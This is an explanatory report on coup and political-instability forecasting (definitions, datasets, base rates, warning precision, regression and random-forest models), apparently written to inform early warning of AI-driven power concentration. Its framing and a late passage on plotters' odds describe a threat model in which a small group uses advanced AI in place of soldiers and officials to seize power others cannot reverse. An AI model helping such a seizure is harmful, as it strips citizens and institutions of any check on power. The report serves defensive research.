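# Early-warning indicators for AI-driven power concentration: what coup and instability forecasting can teach

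## Coups, other seizures of power, and how often they happen

A coup d'état is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, most often soldiers, to remove the country's chief executive. Political scientists have tried for several decades to forecast coups, civil wars and the collapse of democracies, which are rare but very harmful. The best-known effort is the Political Instability Task Force, a group of mostly academic researchers funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. These forecasters look for leading indicators, which are measurements that change early enough before an event for someone to act.

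Seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a small group might one day use advanced AI to replace them. AI-driven power concentration means a small group using advanced AI to gain or keep power that others can no longer check or reverse. Nobody has yet recorded a case of it, so anyone who wants early warning has to borrow from fields that do have cases.

### Four kinds of event

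Newspapers use the word "coup" loosely, but political scientists distinguish coups from other seizures of power. In the strict sense, a coup is an attempt by insiders to unseat the chief executive. In Colombia in 1953, for example, General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla ousted President Laureano Gómez. The insiders need not be military officers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win support across the military.

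In a self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*), a leader who already holds office unlawfully removes the checks on his or her own power. President Mamadou Tandja of Niger did this in 2009, when he dissolved a court that opposed him and called a referendum to get himself a third term. Soldiers overthrew him the following year.

Irregular leadership change is a much wider category than coups. It includes any removal of a leader by force or outside the rules, no matter who does it. Idi Amin's fall in Uganda in 1979 was irregular but not a coup, because the Tanzanian army invaded and drove him into exile.

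Adverse regime change concerns institutions rather than individuals. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, gives the Task Force's definition. Most cases are sharp moves away from democracy, which the Task Force identifies by a drop of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs over 21 points from autocracy to democracy. The definition also covers the collapse of central authority, the contested break-up of a state, and the overthrow of a government by a radical revolutionary regime. Iran in 1979 is one of the paper's examples.

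These categories overlap. A bloodless coup against an elected government is usually also an adverse regime change, while a coup in which one general replaces another usually is not. A self-coup can wreck a country's institutions without a change of leader. Self-coups matter for AI because a group that already holds power might use the technology to stay there, and a warning system built only around the removal of leaders would miss it.

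### What gets onto the list

It can be hard to tell whether an event was a coup attempt, although the political scientist Claude Welch called a coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date" in 1970. In Niger's most recent case, on 29 August 2026, soldiers clashed for hours with forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital, Niamey. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) described a mutiny and cited state media on "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) described an apparent attempt to seize power. Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) used "coup" in the headline and "mutiny" in the text.

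Whether the revolt in Niamey was a coup attempt depends on whom the rebels targeted. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only "illegal and overt attempts" in which soldiers or other members of the state elite try to remove the chief executive. They classed a revolt by Nepalese police over poor food rations as a mutiny because nobody challenged the prime minister. In Niamey, a security source told the news agency AFP that the rebels had tried to enter the presidential palace and that the presidential guard had pushed them back. Powell and Thyne tentatively added the event to their data the same day and left the outcome open for a week.

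The week's wait is needed because Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019), a rival list compiled for the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation, requires a month. Both thresholds are arbitrary, as Powell and Thyne admit of theirs. They considered a more principled test, whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but rejected it because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. Someone coding an AI-enabled seizure would face a harder version of this problem, because there is no natural number of days after which to count someone as holding "power that others can no longer reverse".

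The compilers also disagree about who can carry out a coup, and against whom. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes outsiders through its category of "dissident coup", which covers small groups of discontented people who may be former officials, religious leaders, civilians or business owners. If a private company's leaders used AI to displace a government, the Cline Center would classify that as a coup. Powell and Thyne's rules would count it only if people within the state took a leading part.

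Whether the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 counts as a coup attempt depends on the definition. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classed it as both an attempted dissident coup and an attempted auto-coup, the center's term for a self-coup. Its reasoning was that organised groups, and President Trump himself, had tried to displace Congress's authority to certify an election. The center's definition covers attacks on any top branch of a national government. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes the event because nobody was trying to unseat the sitting executive.

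Coders can classify the same event differently even when their definitions look alike. When the Honduran military removed President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009, Powell and Thyne recorded a coup. Marshall and Marshall classify it as a forced resignation and note that Congress then followed constitutional procedure in naming a successor.

Coup datasets also differ in how they treat plots. Powell and Thyne exclude them, partly because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression. Marshall and Marshall record them separately and warn that their coverage of plots is weaker. The Cline Center includes conspiracies that the authorities foiled before anyone acted.

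Powell and Thyne rejected most of the alleged coups they checked against these rules. They pooled 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier datasets, then merged 882 entries that lacked exact dates into better-documented ones. Of the 1,259 alleged coups that remained, 809 failed their checks. They could find no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of these cases. Another 167 involved no overt attempt, 153 were rebel fighting, and 52 were self-coups. Smaller groups were legal removals, popular protests, assassinations by outsiders and foreign invasions. After adding a few cases from their own news search, they had 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

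An event that was rejected as a coup may be accepted later. According to the Cline Center's published version history, its researchers went back through the events that Powell and Thyne had rejected and accepted 66 of them in January 2025. A year later they added 47 more from Colpus, another academic coup dataset. The center's total rose from 975 events in December 2022 to 1,161 in February 2026, and these two reviews account for more than half of that rise. Conspiracies make up half of the net increase.

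The Political Instability Task Force counts adverse regime changes, civil wars (at least 1,000 deaths in total and at least 100 a year), genocides, and politicides (mass killings of political opponents). When several of these overlap in one country, or follow each other within five years, the Task Force treats them as a single episode. About half of its episodes combine events in this way. The Task Force leaves out many coups because they leave the country's institutions largely unchanged.

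| Compilers | What enters the list | Test of success | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Overt, illegal attempts by state insiders against the chief executive | Seven days in power | 457 attempts, 1950–2010; 227 successful |
| Marshall and Marshall | Forceful seizures of executive office by a faction of the political elite | One month in power | 225 successful, end of Second World War to November 2017 |
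| Cline Center | Organised, irregular efforts by insiders or outsiders against the executive or another top branch, including conspiracies | Removal of the target or seizure of its authority | 1,161 events, 1945 to early 2026; 472 successful |
| Goldstone and colleagues | Civil wars, adverse regime changes, genocides and politicides | None | 141 episodes, 1955–2003 |

The figure of 225 comes from the Pew Research Center, which used the Center for Systemic Peace's data just after the army moved against Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. The Cline Center lists about twice as many successful coups as either of the other two sources, mostly because it defines coups more broadly; its few extra years of coverage cannot account for the gap. If a forecaster trained a model on one list and scored it on another, the model's measured accuracy would change even if its predictions stayed the same.

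### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event occurs per unit of observation, before taking any predictors into account. The usual unit is the country-year, which is one country observed for one year. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 instability episodes in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, a rate of 1.9%. Onsets became less common towards the end of the period, with 35 from 1955 to 1964, 35 from 1965 to 1974, 26 from 1975 to 1984, 28 from 1985 to 1994 and 17 from 1995 to 2003. The number of independent states grew over the same period, so onsets per country fell more steeply than the raw counts.

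Coup attempts are more frequent. The Powell–Thyne list recorded 491 attempts from 1950 to the end of 2023, 245 of them successful. Those years cover more than 12,000 country-years, so there were about four attempts per 100 country-years. The share of country-years with any attempt is lower, because some countries have several in one year. *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Aya and Tucker 2026), counts 308 attempts in the same data between 1970 and 2023, spread over only 251 country-years.

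There has been a long decline that the average does not show. Subtracting one published total from another gives rough figures for three periods. The last column is based on assumed averages of about 105, 165 and 195 independent states for those periods, in order.

| Period | Attempts (approx.) | Per year | Per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1969 | 183 | 9 | 9 |
| 1970–2010 | 274 | 7 | 4 |
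| 2011–2023 | 34 | 3 | 1 |

The totals come from different releases of a list that its compilers keep revising, so the exact counts are unreliable. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. About half of all attempts have succeeded, but the share varies over time. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

Coup attempts have recently clustered in sub-Saharan Africa, despite the low global figure since 2011. In Aya and Tucker's data, six of the region's 92 country-years since the start of 2022 had a coup attempt, or 6.5%. The counts for 2025 and 2026 are still provisional. The Cline Center's February 2026 release ends in the early weeks of that year, and a week after publishing it the center corrected its entry for Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, which it had wrongly tagged as a conspiracy. The most recent attempt on Powell and Thyne's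 list is the one in Niger in August 2026, and they have announced substantial revisions to the whole dataset.

Self-coups need their own base rate, since the main coup lists either leave them out or count them separately. An estimated 148 self-coup attempts took place between 1946 and 2022, or about two a year, and 38 of the 148 were in democracies.

The odds of a coup depend heavily on how a country is governed. Military regimes make up 5.6% of country-years since 1950 but account for more than 22% of coups. Personalist regimes, in which one leader controls the army, policy and the succession, make up 13% of country-years and account for 23% of coups. Dominant-party regimes, such as Mexico's for most of the twentieth century, make up 22.6% of country-years but account for only 16.7% of coups. At an overall rate of four attempts per 100 country-years, these shares imply about 16 per 100 under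 military rule, seven under personalist rule and three under a dominant party.

All other regimes, including democracies and monarchies, have between two and three attempts per 100 country-years. That figure is too high for established democracies, because it mixes them with new ones, where elected governments are much easier to topple. Regional counts give a better estimate. Powell and Thyne found 169 attempts in Africa from 1950 to 2010 and 12 in Europe. If Europe had about 33 states on average, its rate was around 0.6 per 100 country-years. That includes the dictatorships of southern and eastern Europe, so the rate for a long-established democracy is probably well below one per 100.

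The largest AI developers work in the United States, an old democracy, and China, a dominant-party state. History therefore suggests a low starting probability for an ordinary coup in either country. This is a reasonable starting estimate, but it is not enough on its own because it rests on very few events, all from a time when plotters needed people to carry out their orders.

### Scoring a warning

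Rare events are hard to warn of well. Suppose a forecaster watches 1,000 country-years in which 10 coups occur, a base rate of 1%. The forecaster issues warnings for 100 of those country-years and correctly warns of eight coups, so the other 92 warnings are false alarms.

| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| No warning | 2 | 898 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

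The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of actual events that a warning preceded, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave a warning, here 92 out of 990, or 9.3%. Both rates look respectable, but precision, the share of warnings that an event followed, is only 8 out of 100, so an official who acted on every warning would be responding to an event that wasn't coming 92% of the time.

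The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Both start from the 92 false alarms, but the first divides them by all the quiet country-years and the second by all the warnings. When events are rare, the two figures can differ greatly, as they do here.

Overall accuracy is even less helpful. This forecaster is right in 906 cases out of 1,000, while someone who never issued a warning would be right in 990 but miss every coup.

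Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the forecaster's skill. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *h* stays at 80% and *f* at 9.3%, the same forecaster's precision rises to about 26% in a group of countries where coups occur in 4% of country-years. Where the base rate is one in 1,000, precision drops below 1%, and the forecaster issues more than 100 warnings for each correct one. An indicator that works tolerably among military regimes could therefore be close to useless among old democracies, even if it distinguishes dangerous years from safe ones equally well in both.

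A forecaster can trade one kind of error for another by changing the threshold for issuing a warning. Suppose a lower threshold produces 300 warnings and catches all 10 coups. The hit rate rises to 100%, but the false alarm rate also rises, to 29%, and precision falls to 3.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed coup does compared with a needless response, which the table doesn't show. Real systems have a mixed record on these measures.

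The table also omits lead time, the interval between a warning and the event. Goldstone and colleagues take their measurements two years before the onset of instability, which leaves time for diplomacy or a change in aid. A warning issued the night before a coup would be counted in the same cell as theirs, although hardly anyone could use it.

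## How forecasting models estimate the risk, and which conditions predict it

Goldstone and colleagues used a case-control study, a method from epidemiology, to rank countries by their risk of instability two years ahead. Doctors who study a rare cancer, for example, usually compare people who have the disease with similar people who don't and look for what differs between the groups, rather than following a whole population and waiting for cases. The method suits coups and civil wars because nearly every country-year is uneventful, so most of the information lies in the few in which a crisis begins.

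### Matching unstable countries with stable ones

The Task Force could use only 117 of its 141 instability episodes, because the others began at the start of the period or in countries too new to have records from two years earlier. For each usable onset, the researchers randomly picked three stable countries from the same region at the same date, which gave them 351 controls. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they chose three other countries in the region that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data from 1967. They drew three sets of controls and got almost the same results with each.

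Without the matching, many of the controls would have been stable years from Europe and North America, and the comparison would mostly have shown that Africa is less stable than Europe.

The researchers then turned to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of an onset and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are a country's conditions, then

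log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The odds of an onset are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. A one-unit rise in a condition multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of the condition's coefficient, *b*. This multiplier is called the odds ratio.

Conditional logistic regression applies the formula inside each matched set of four. The four countries share a region and a year, so whatever those add to the risk cancels out. If *s*₁ stands for the sum *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … in country 1, the probability that country 1 is the one that became unstable is

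*e*^*s*₁ / (*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂ + *e*^*s*₃ + *e*^*s*₄).

The computer finds the coefficients that make the actual onsets most probable. Suppose one country in a set of four has a condition with an odds ratio of 37, and the other three lack it but are otherwise identical. The formula gives that country a probability of 37 / (37 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 92.5%, of being the one in the set that had the onset.

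That figure is not a forecast, because Goldstone and colleagues chose each set to include one country that became unstable. To get real probabilities, they re-estimated the model without the matched sets and then corrected for oversampling onsets. The odds of an onset are 1 to 3 in the sample but about 1 to 52 in the world, so the correction divides the estimated odds by roughly 17.

### Four predictors

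Regime type is the most powerful of the model's four predictors. Goldstone and colleagues sorted countries into five categories using two components of the Polity scale: how openly a country selects its chief executive and how freely groups compete for influence. Full autocracies, such as North Korea, have neither open selection nor free competition, while full democracies have both. Partial autocracies either hold competitive elections while repressing participation, or allow participation but close the top office to competition. Partial democracies elect their leaders competitively, but the elections are not quite fair or participation is not quite open. The fifth category, which included Thailand before its 2006 coup, is partial democracies with factionalism, a polarised, winner-take-all struggle between blocs with narrow interests.

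The other predictors are infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four bordering states, and severe state-led discrimination against a minority.

| Condition | Odds ratio, all onsets (95% interval) | Civil war onsets | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16.0) | 7.0 | 17.3 |
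| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–17.8) | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* (0.7–10.2) | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| Infant mortality, 75th against 25th percentile | 6.6 (2.9–14.9) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more bordering states | 22.0 (3.4–142) | 16.7 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 | 0.6* |

*The regime rows compare each type with full autocracy. An asterisk marks a ratio that is not statistically distinguishable from 1 at the 5% level.*

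An odds ratio of 37 multiplies the odds of an onset by 37, which is close to multiplying the probability by 37 only when the probability is very small. If a full autocracy had a 0.5% chance of an onset, a factional partial democracy in the same circumstances would have a chance of about 16%. The estimates are also imprecise. Only 11 onsets occurred in countries with four or more neighbours in conflict, so the true odds ratio for that condition could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 100.

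The risk is low for full autocracies and full democracies, and high for regimes in between. Goldstone and colleagues classify China as a full autocracy and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, as a full democracy. Both countries therefore fall into low-risk categories in the model, as they do in the coup record.

### Why larger models added little

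Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many variables, with separate models for different kinds of instability. They tested dozens of candidates, including economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports, the share of young people in the population and the leader's years in office. None was significant once the four predictors were in the model. On the same data, the variables from James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known study of civil war classified about 71% of cases correctly, compared with about 82% for the four predictors.

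They also tried neural networks, which can fit almost any curve or interaction, but these did not do substantially better. The most likely explanation is that the data contain too few events. The four predictors already require seven coefficients, and 117 onsets are not enough to estimate a much more complex model reliably. A flexible model fitted to so few events tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the past data. The regime categories may also have already captured some of what the networks could have found, since they allow for a hump-shaped relationship between regime type and risk.

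Many of the rejected variables also duplicate one another. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of −0.86 between infant mortality and life expectancy, so a model that includes one gains little from adding the other.

Baillie and colleagues reached a similar answer with a different method. They used all 5,421 available country-years from 1976 to 2017, which contained 109 onsets, because the data were free and they saw no reason to discard most of the stable years. They began with the best single predictor and added others one at a time for as long as the forecasts clearly improved. They scored the forecasts by averaging precision across all possible hit rates, a measure on which a random ranking would score about 0.02. For forecasts one year ahead, regime type alone scored 0.055. Adding infant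 mortality raised the score to 0.093, and adding the number of years since the last instability raised it to 0.108. A fourth predictor raised it to 0.120, but that gain missed their significance threshold of one in a thousand. For forecasts two years ahead, the fourth predictor added almost nothing.

The lasso, a form of regression that starts with every candidate predictor and shrinks the weak coefficients to zero, kept 11 predictors on average, and the set differed on each run. For 2000 to 2015, it scored half as well as the three-predictor model when forecasting one year ahead and equally well when forecasting two years ahead.

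Small models are also less likely to become unusable, because they depend on fewer data sources. The official coding of state-led discrimination stopped in 2009, according to Baillie and colleagues, so researchers can no longer run the Task Force's model as published, since discrimination is one of its four predictors.

### Is factionalism just early violence?

The political scientist James Vreeland objected in 2008 that the model's best predictor, factionalism, is partly circular. Polity's coders count low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, as a sign of factionalism. If a country is coded as factional because people are already fighting, the model is using existing violence to forecast civil war.

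Goldstone and colleagues responded to the objection that factionalism merely stood in for unrest by adding several measures of civil violence and protest, from a separate data collection, to the model. If the objection were right, the coefficient on factionalism should have shrunk, but neither the regime coefficients nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that factionalism captures a relationship among political elites.

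The reply shows that factionalism is more than a copy of those particular measures of unrest, but it does not rule out that the other dataset missed some violence, or that coders rated a country's politics as more polarised because they knew what happened next. An official who only wants a warning might not mind some circularity, since intimidation at the polls is a usable signal if it comes two years early. Circularity matters much more to someone who wants to know whether calming a factional struggle would prevent a war.

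Adverse regime changes have a related problem, because the Task Force defines most of them by a fall on the same Polity scale used for the predictor. Baillie and colleagues point out that a move towards democracy never counts as adverse. A full autocracy near the bottom of the scale also cannot fall six points, so it can enter the list only through collapse, break-up or revolution. Full autocracy is the baseline for every regime ratio in the table, so an artificially low onset rate there inflates them all. The ratio of 157 is probably so high partly for this reason and partly because it rests on only 49 onsets.

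### Who is at risk, and when

The Task Force sponsored *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), which forecasts irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries. Its forecasts distinguish countries where coups don't happen, such as Sweden, from countries that may be between coups, such as Mali. Ordinary logistic regression treats a month without a coup as the same outcome in both. The data contain 45 irregular leadership changes in about 26,000 country-months, a base rate of 0.17%.

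They used split-population duration models. A duration model estimates how long something lasts, such as a patient's survival or a leader's tenure. The split-population version adds the possibility that some countries are effectively immune. Let π be the probability of immunity, *f*(*t*) the chance that a country at risk has its event at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) the chance that it gets past *t* without one. A country that has an event at *t* contributes

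(1 − π) × *f*(*t*)

to the likelihood, the quantity that the estimation tries to make as large as possible. A country that is still quiet at *t* contributes

π + (1 − π) × *S*(*t*),

because it is either immune or at risk but lucky so far. Thousands of uneventful months therefore need not drag down the estimated danger in the countries that are exposed.

The forecast for a given month is the probability that the country is at risk multiplied by the hazard, which is the chance that an at-risk country has an event that month, given that it has gone this long without one. A country with a 60% probability of being at risk and a 2% hazard would have a forecast of 1.2%. Beger and colleagues used slow-moving conditions, such as income and the level of repression, to estimate the probability of being at risk, and fast-moving ones, such as monthly counts of protests and threats that software extracts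 from news reports, to estimate the hazard. In one of their models, Thailand's probability of being at risk stays at 1 throughout, so its forecast changes only with the hazard.

The mathematics cannot make up for having only 45 events. Beger and colleagues built seven such models, each on a theme such as protest, finance or contagion from neighbouring countries, and combined them, weighting each by its past accuracy and distinctiveness. The contagion model received 68% of the weight and a model of conflict within the government 29%. The other five, including a reworked version of the Task Force's model, received less than 1% each. Several of the at-risk equations have very large coefficients that are far from statistically significant, which usually means that the data are insufficient to estimate them reliably.

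The method also requires a label for countries that have not yet had an event. Beger and colleagues follow convention and code them as not at risk, while admitting that later events may prove the label wrong. This convention would be useless for AI-driven power concentration, because no country has yet had such an event and all would be coded as not at risk.

### Forests of decision trees

In *Political Fragility* (2024), Aliona Cebotari and six other economists at the International Monetary Fund took the opposite approach to the Task Force, using a flexible model with 55 predictors. They trained it on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019 to forecast coup attempts one year ahead. Coup attempts occurred in 2.6% of the country-years.

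The economists' model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the country-years into two groups by some threshold, such as whether growth was above 2%, and keeps splitting the resulting groups until they are fairly uniform. A single deep tree fits its training data too closely. To reduce this problem, the economists grew 1,000 trees, each on a different random sample of the data, considered only a random subset of the predictors at each split, and averaged the results. In tests on later years, the forest ranked countries better than XGBoost, a method that builds trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it.

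Some analysts duplicate rare events or give them extra weight before training a random forest, but *Political Fragility* does not describe such a step. Its forecasts are useful for ranking countries by risk, but a user who waited for a coup probability above 50% would never get a warning, because even the highest-ranked countries got no more than about 20%.

| Work | Events in the data | How the model copes with so many non-events |
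|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues | 117 onsets, 351 controls | Drops most stable years, then corrects for the base rate |
| Baillie and colleagues | 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years | Keeps every year but allows only three predictors |
| Beger and colleagues | 45 leadership changes in about 26,000 country-months | Separates immune countries from those at risk but quiet so far |
| *Political Fragility* | Coup attempts in 2.6% of country-years | Averages 1,000 trees and ranks countries by the result |

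The forest model can detect thresholds that a linear model would miss. Higher income is associated with fewer coups only up to about $2,500 per person, adjusted for prices, and faster growth only up to 5 or 6% a year. Weak growth and high inflation together predict a higher risk than either does alone. But the paper acknowledges that the model mostly picks up lasting differences between countries and is less sensitive to short-term pressures. The model also leaves out immediate triggers, which the paper describes as close to random. In Niger in July 2023, for example, the dismissal of the head of the presidential guard reportedly set off the coup.

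### Which coup predictors survive

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but most studies test only a few of them. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) checked how much the results depend on which ones are tested. They gathered 66 predictors from 42 earlier studies and ran more than three million regressions on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included a core of common predictors (income, growth, democracy and the country's coup history), and together the regressions covered every possible combination of up to three others. A predictor counts as robust if its estimated effect has the same sign in almost all the regressions that include it.

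One version of the analysis compares countries with others in their region, and the other compares each country with itself at different times. The table gives the share of regressions in which each predictor was significant at the 5% level.

| Predictor | Compared within region | Compared within country | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any earlier coup | 99% | 73% | Within region only |
| Government crises | 98% | 97% | Yes |
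| State repression | 82% | 83% | Yes |
| Slow economic growth | 79% | 69% | Yes |
| Purges | 76% | 83% | Yes |
| Insecure property rights | 68% | 83% | Yes |
| Income per head | 22% | 38% | No |
| Democracy | 1% | 20% | No |

A recent coup has the best record as a predictor. It passes the regional test easily, and coup history ranks near the top in the IMF forest, where the risk drops sharply only after about 23 years without a coup. The within-country result is weaker because a country can have its first coup only once, which leaves little change over time to measure. The link between past and future events seems specific to coups. For instability in general, Goldstone and colleagues found no sign that earlier episodes raised the risk of new ones, and Baillie and colleagues found that the risk rose slightly the longer a country had been stable.

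Government crises are nearly as reliable as predictors, and they have the advantage of changing quickly. In Gassebner and colleagues' regressions, each crisis adds about 0.6 percentage points to the monthly probability of a coup attempt, compared with a long-run average of about 0.3%.

Economic shocks also predict the risk, though the evidence for them is weaker. Slow growth passes both versions of the test and is among the forest's main predictors. But it added nothing to the Task Force's model of instability, and Beger and colleagues' finance model received almost no weight. The evidence on poverty is mixed, since income fails Gassebner and colleagues' test but ranks high among the forest's predictors. A threshold at $2,500 could explain the difference, because Gassebner and colleagues fitted a single slope across all incomes.

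Studies disagree about how much regime type matters, probably because they measure it differently. Goldstone and colleagues found it the strongest predictor, while Gassebner and colleagues found that democracy hardly matters. But Gassebner and colleagues used a yes-or-no measure, which puts a settled democracy in the same class as a factional one. If risk peaks between full autocracy and full democracy, the autocratic and democratic halves of the scale can have similar average risk. The IMF forest supports this reading, since very autocratic and very liberal governments both have low coup probabilities in its full sample. In sub-Saharan Africa, though, the most autocratic governments had most of the coups.

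Military influence has the weakest statistical support, even though soldiers carry out most coups. Studies have examined the size of the army, its budget, its division into rival forces and whether the chief executive is an officer. None of these passed Gassebner and colleagues' test, yet military regimes have far more than their share of coups. Most military regimes began with a coup, which is probably why knowing that the chief executive is an officer adds little to a regression that already includes the date of the last coup. In the random forest model, armed forces above about 1% of the labour force are associated with a higher risk, while rising military spending is associated with a lower one.

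Gassebner and colleagues stress that a predictor that fails this test could still be relevant. They measured association within the data and made no predictions for later years, so passing the test doesn't prove that a predictor can forecast coups either. Some of the predictors that passed are also hard to explain. For example, faster population growth goes with fewer coups, which they did not expect and could not account for.

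### Predictors and causes

A forecaster needs a condition that reliably accompanies the event and that someone can measure in time, whether or not it causes the event. Infant mortality is a good predictor of instability, but hardly anyone thinks it causes governments to fall. Baillie and colleagues suggest that it reflects how well a society meets basic needs. A vaccination campaign could lower infant mortality, and with it a country's estimated risk, without making the country's politics any less dangerous.

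Anyone who wants to prevent a coup needs to know how changing a condition would affect the risk, and the models can't show this. Baillie and colleagues estimate that in 2002 the Central African Republic had a 30% chance of instability within two years. The same model gives 3% if one enters the country as a full democracy, but the difference doesn't measure what becoming a democracy would have done. Nobody could have made the country a full democracy without changing anything else, and Goldstone and colleagues warn that reform often leads through a factional stage between autocracy and democracy, where the risk is highest.

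Some researchers who caution against treating predictors as causes still base policy advice on them. Baillie and colleagues say infant mortality should not be read as a cause, yet conclude from a similar exercise that encouraging partial democracy in Côte d'Ivoire would have been advantageous. Gassebner and colleagues state that their method shows only correlation, then recommend secure property rights to lower the risk of coups. The IMF economists gave the same caution in 2024, but Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025), in *State Fragility*, propose using each country's main predictors to choose policies that would make it less fragile. These recommendations may be right, but they need other evidence.

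The association between military spending and coup risk could be badly misread. Higher spending might prevent coups by satisfying officers or by paying for special units that guard the president. But rulers who expect trouble may also spend more on the army. High spending would then partly reflect existing danger, and any protective effect would look smaller than it is. A forecaster can use the association for as long as it lasts, but a foreign government deciding whether to fund the army needs to know which of these explanations is true.

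To judge how long it will last, even the forecaster needs some idea of causes. Gassebner and colleagues describe the plotters' decision with a simple formula. People attempt a coup when

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

is better for them than the status quo, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff from winning and *C* the payoff from failing, which is normally negative. They argue that most known predictors work through *p*. A recent coup, for instance, demonstrates that plotters can organise in secret and trust one another to turn up. If advanced AI allowed a small group to act without recruiting many others, *p* could rise in a country with no history of coups, and the coefficients in these models would give no sign of it.

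## How many seizures were foreseen, and how many alarms were false

To test their four-predictor model, Goldstone and colleagues asked how it would have served an analyst who had it in hand in 1994. The analyst ranks the world's countries by their risk of an instability onset in 1995, using conditions in 1993 and coefficients that rest only on data up to 1994. The next year she adds the new data, re-estimates the coefficients and ranks the countries for 1996, and she carries on like this until 2004. She leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, countries less than two years old and countries already in the middle of a crisis. If she issues a warning for the top fifth of each ranking, her ten years of warnings come out like this:

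| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (top fifth of risk) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The hit rate is 18 out of 21, or 86%, and the false alarm rate is 233 out of 1,225, or 19%. Precision is 18 out of 251, or 7%, which means about 13 false alarms for every correct warning. In a typical year the analyst would have warned about 25 countries and seen a crisis begin in roughly two of them.

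The warnings would still have been informative. Crises began in 7.2% of the country-years with a warning and 0.3% of those without, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Warning only about the top tenth of country-years would have caught 14 of the 21 onsets and raised precision to about 11%.

The 86% is based on only 21 onsets, so the model's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. The analyst also couldn't have used this model in 1994, because nobody had yet picked out its four predictors. Goldstone and colleagues chose them using data that ran to 2003 and re-estimated only the coefficients for the test, so 17 of the 21 onsets had already influenced the choice. They identified the other four onsets in a later update, so those provide a cleaner but very small test. The model put three of them in the top fifth (Guinea in 2000, Iran and Yemen in 2004) and missed the ethnic war that began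 in Thailand in 2004.

In the same paper, 87% of country-years in the top tenth of estimated risk had an onset two years later, but this figure is inflated because onsets are overrepresented in the matched samples. Correcting for this lowers it to about 28%. Even 28% applies only to a small, extreme group, because the top tenth of a sample with so many onsets is riskier than the top tenth of the world. For the world as a whole, the test gives 11%.

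### The same model with a rarer event

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much of the 7% comes from the model and how much from the base rate. In terms of odds, it is

odds after a warning = odds before the warning × (hit rate / false alarm rate).

For the global model, the ratio in brackets is 0.857 / 0.190, or about 4.5. Before any warning, the odds of an onset in the test were 21 to 1,225, or 1 to 58. A warning multiplies them by 4.5 and makes them 1 to 13.

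If the event occurs in only 0.1% of country-years, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same warning raises them to about 1 to 222, so precision is about 0.4%.

| Base rate | Example | Precision | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Coup attempts worldwide since 1950 | 16% | 5 |
| 1.7% | Instability onsets in the 1995–2004 test | 7% | 13 |
| 0.6% | Coup attempts in Europe, 1950–2010 | 2.6% | 37 |
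| 0.1% | A hypothetical rarer event | 0.4% | 222 |

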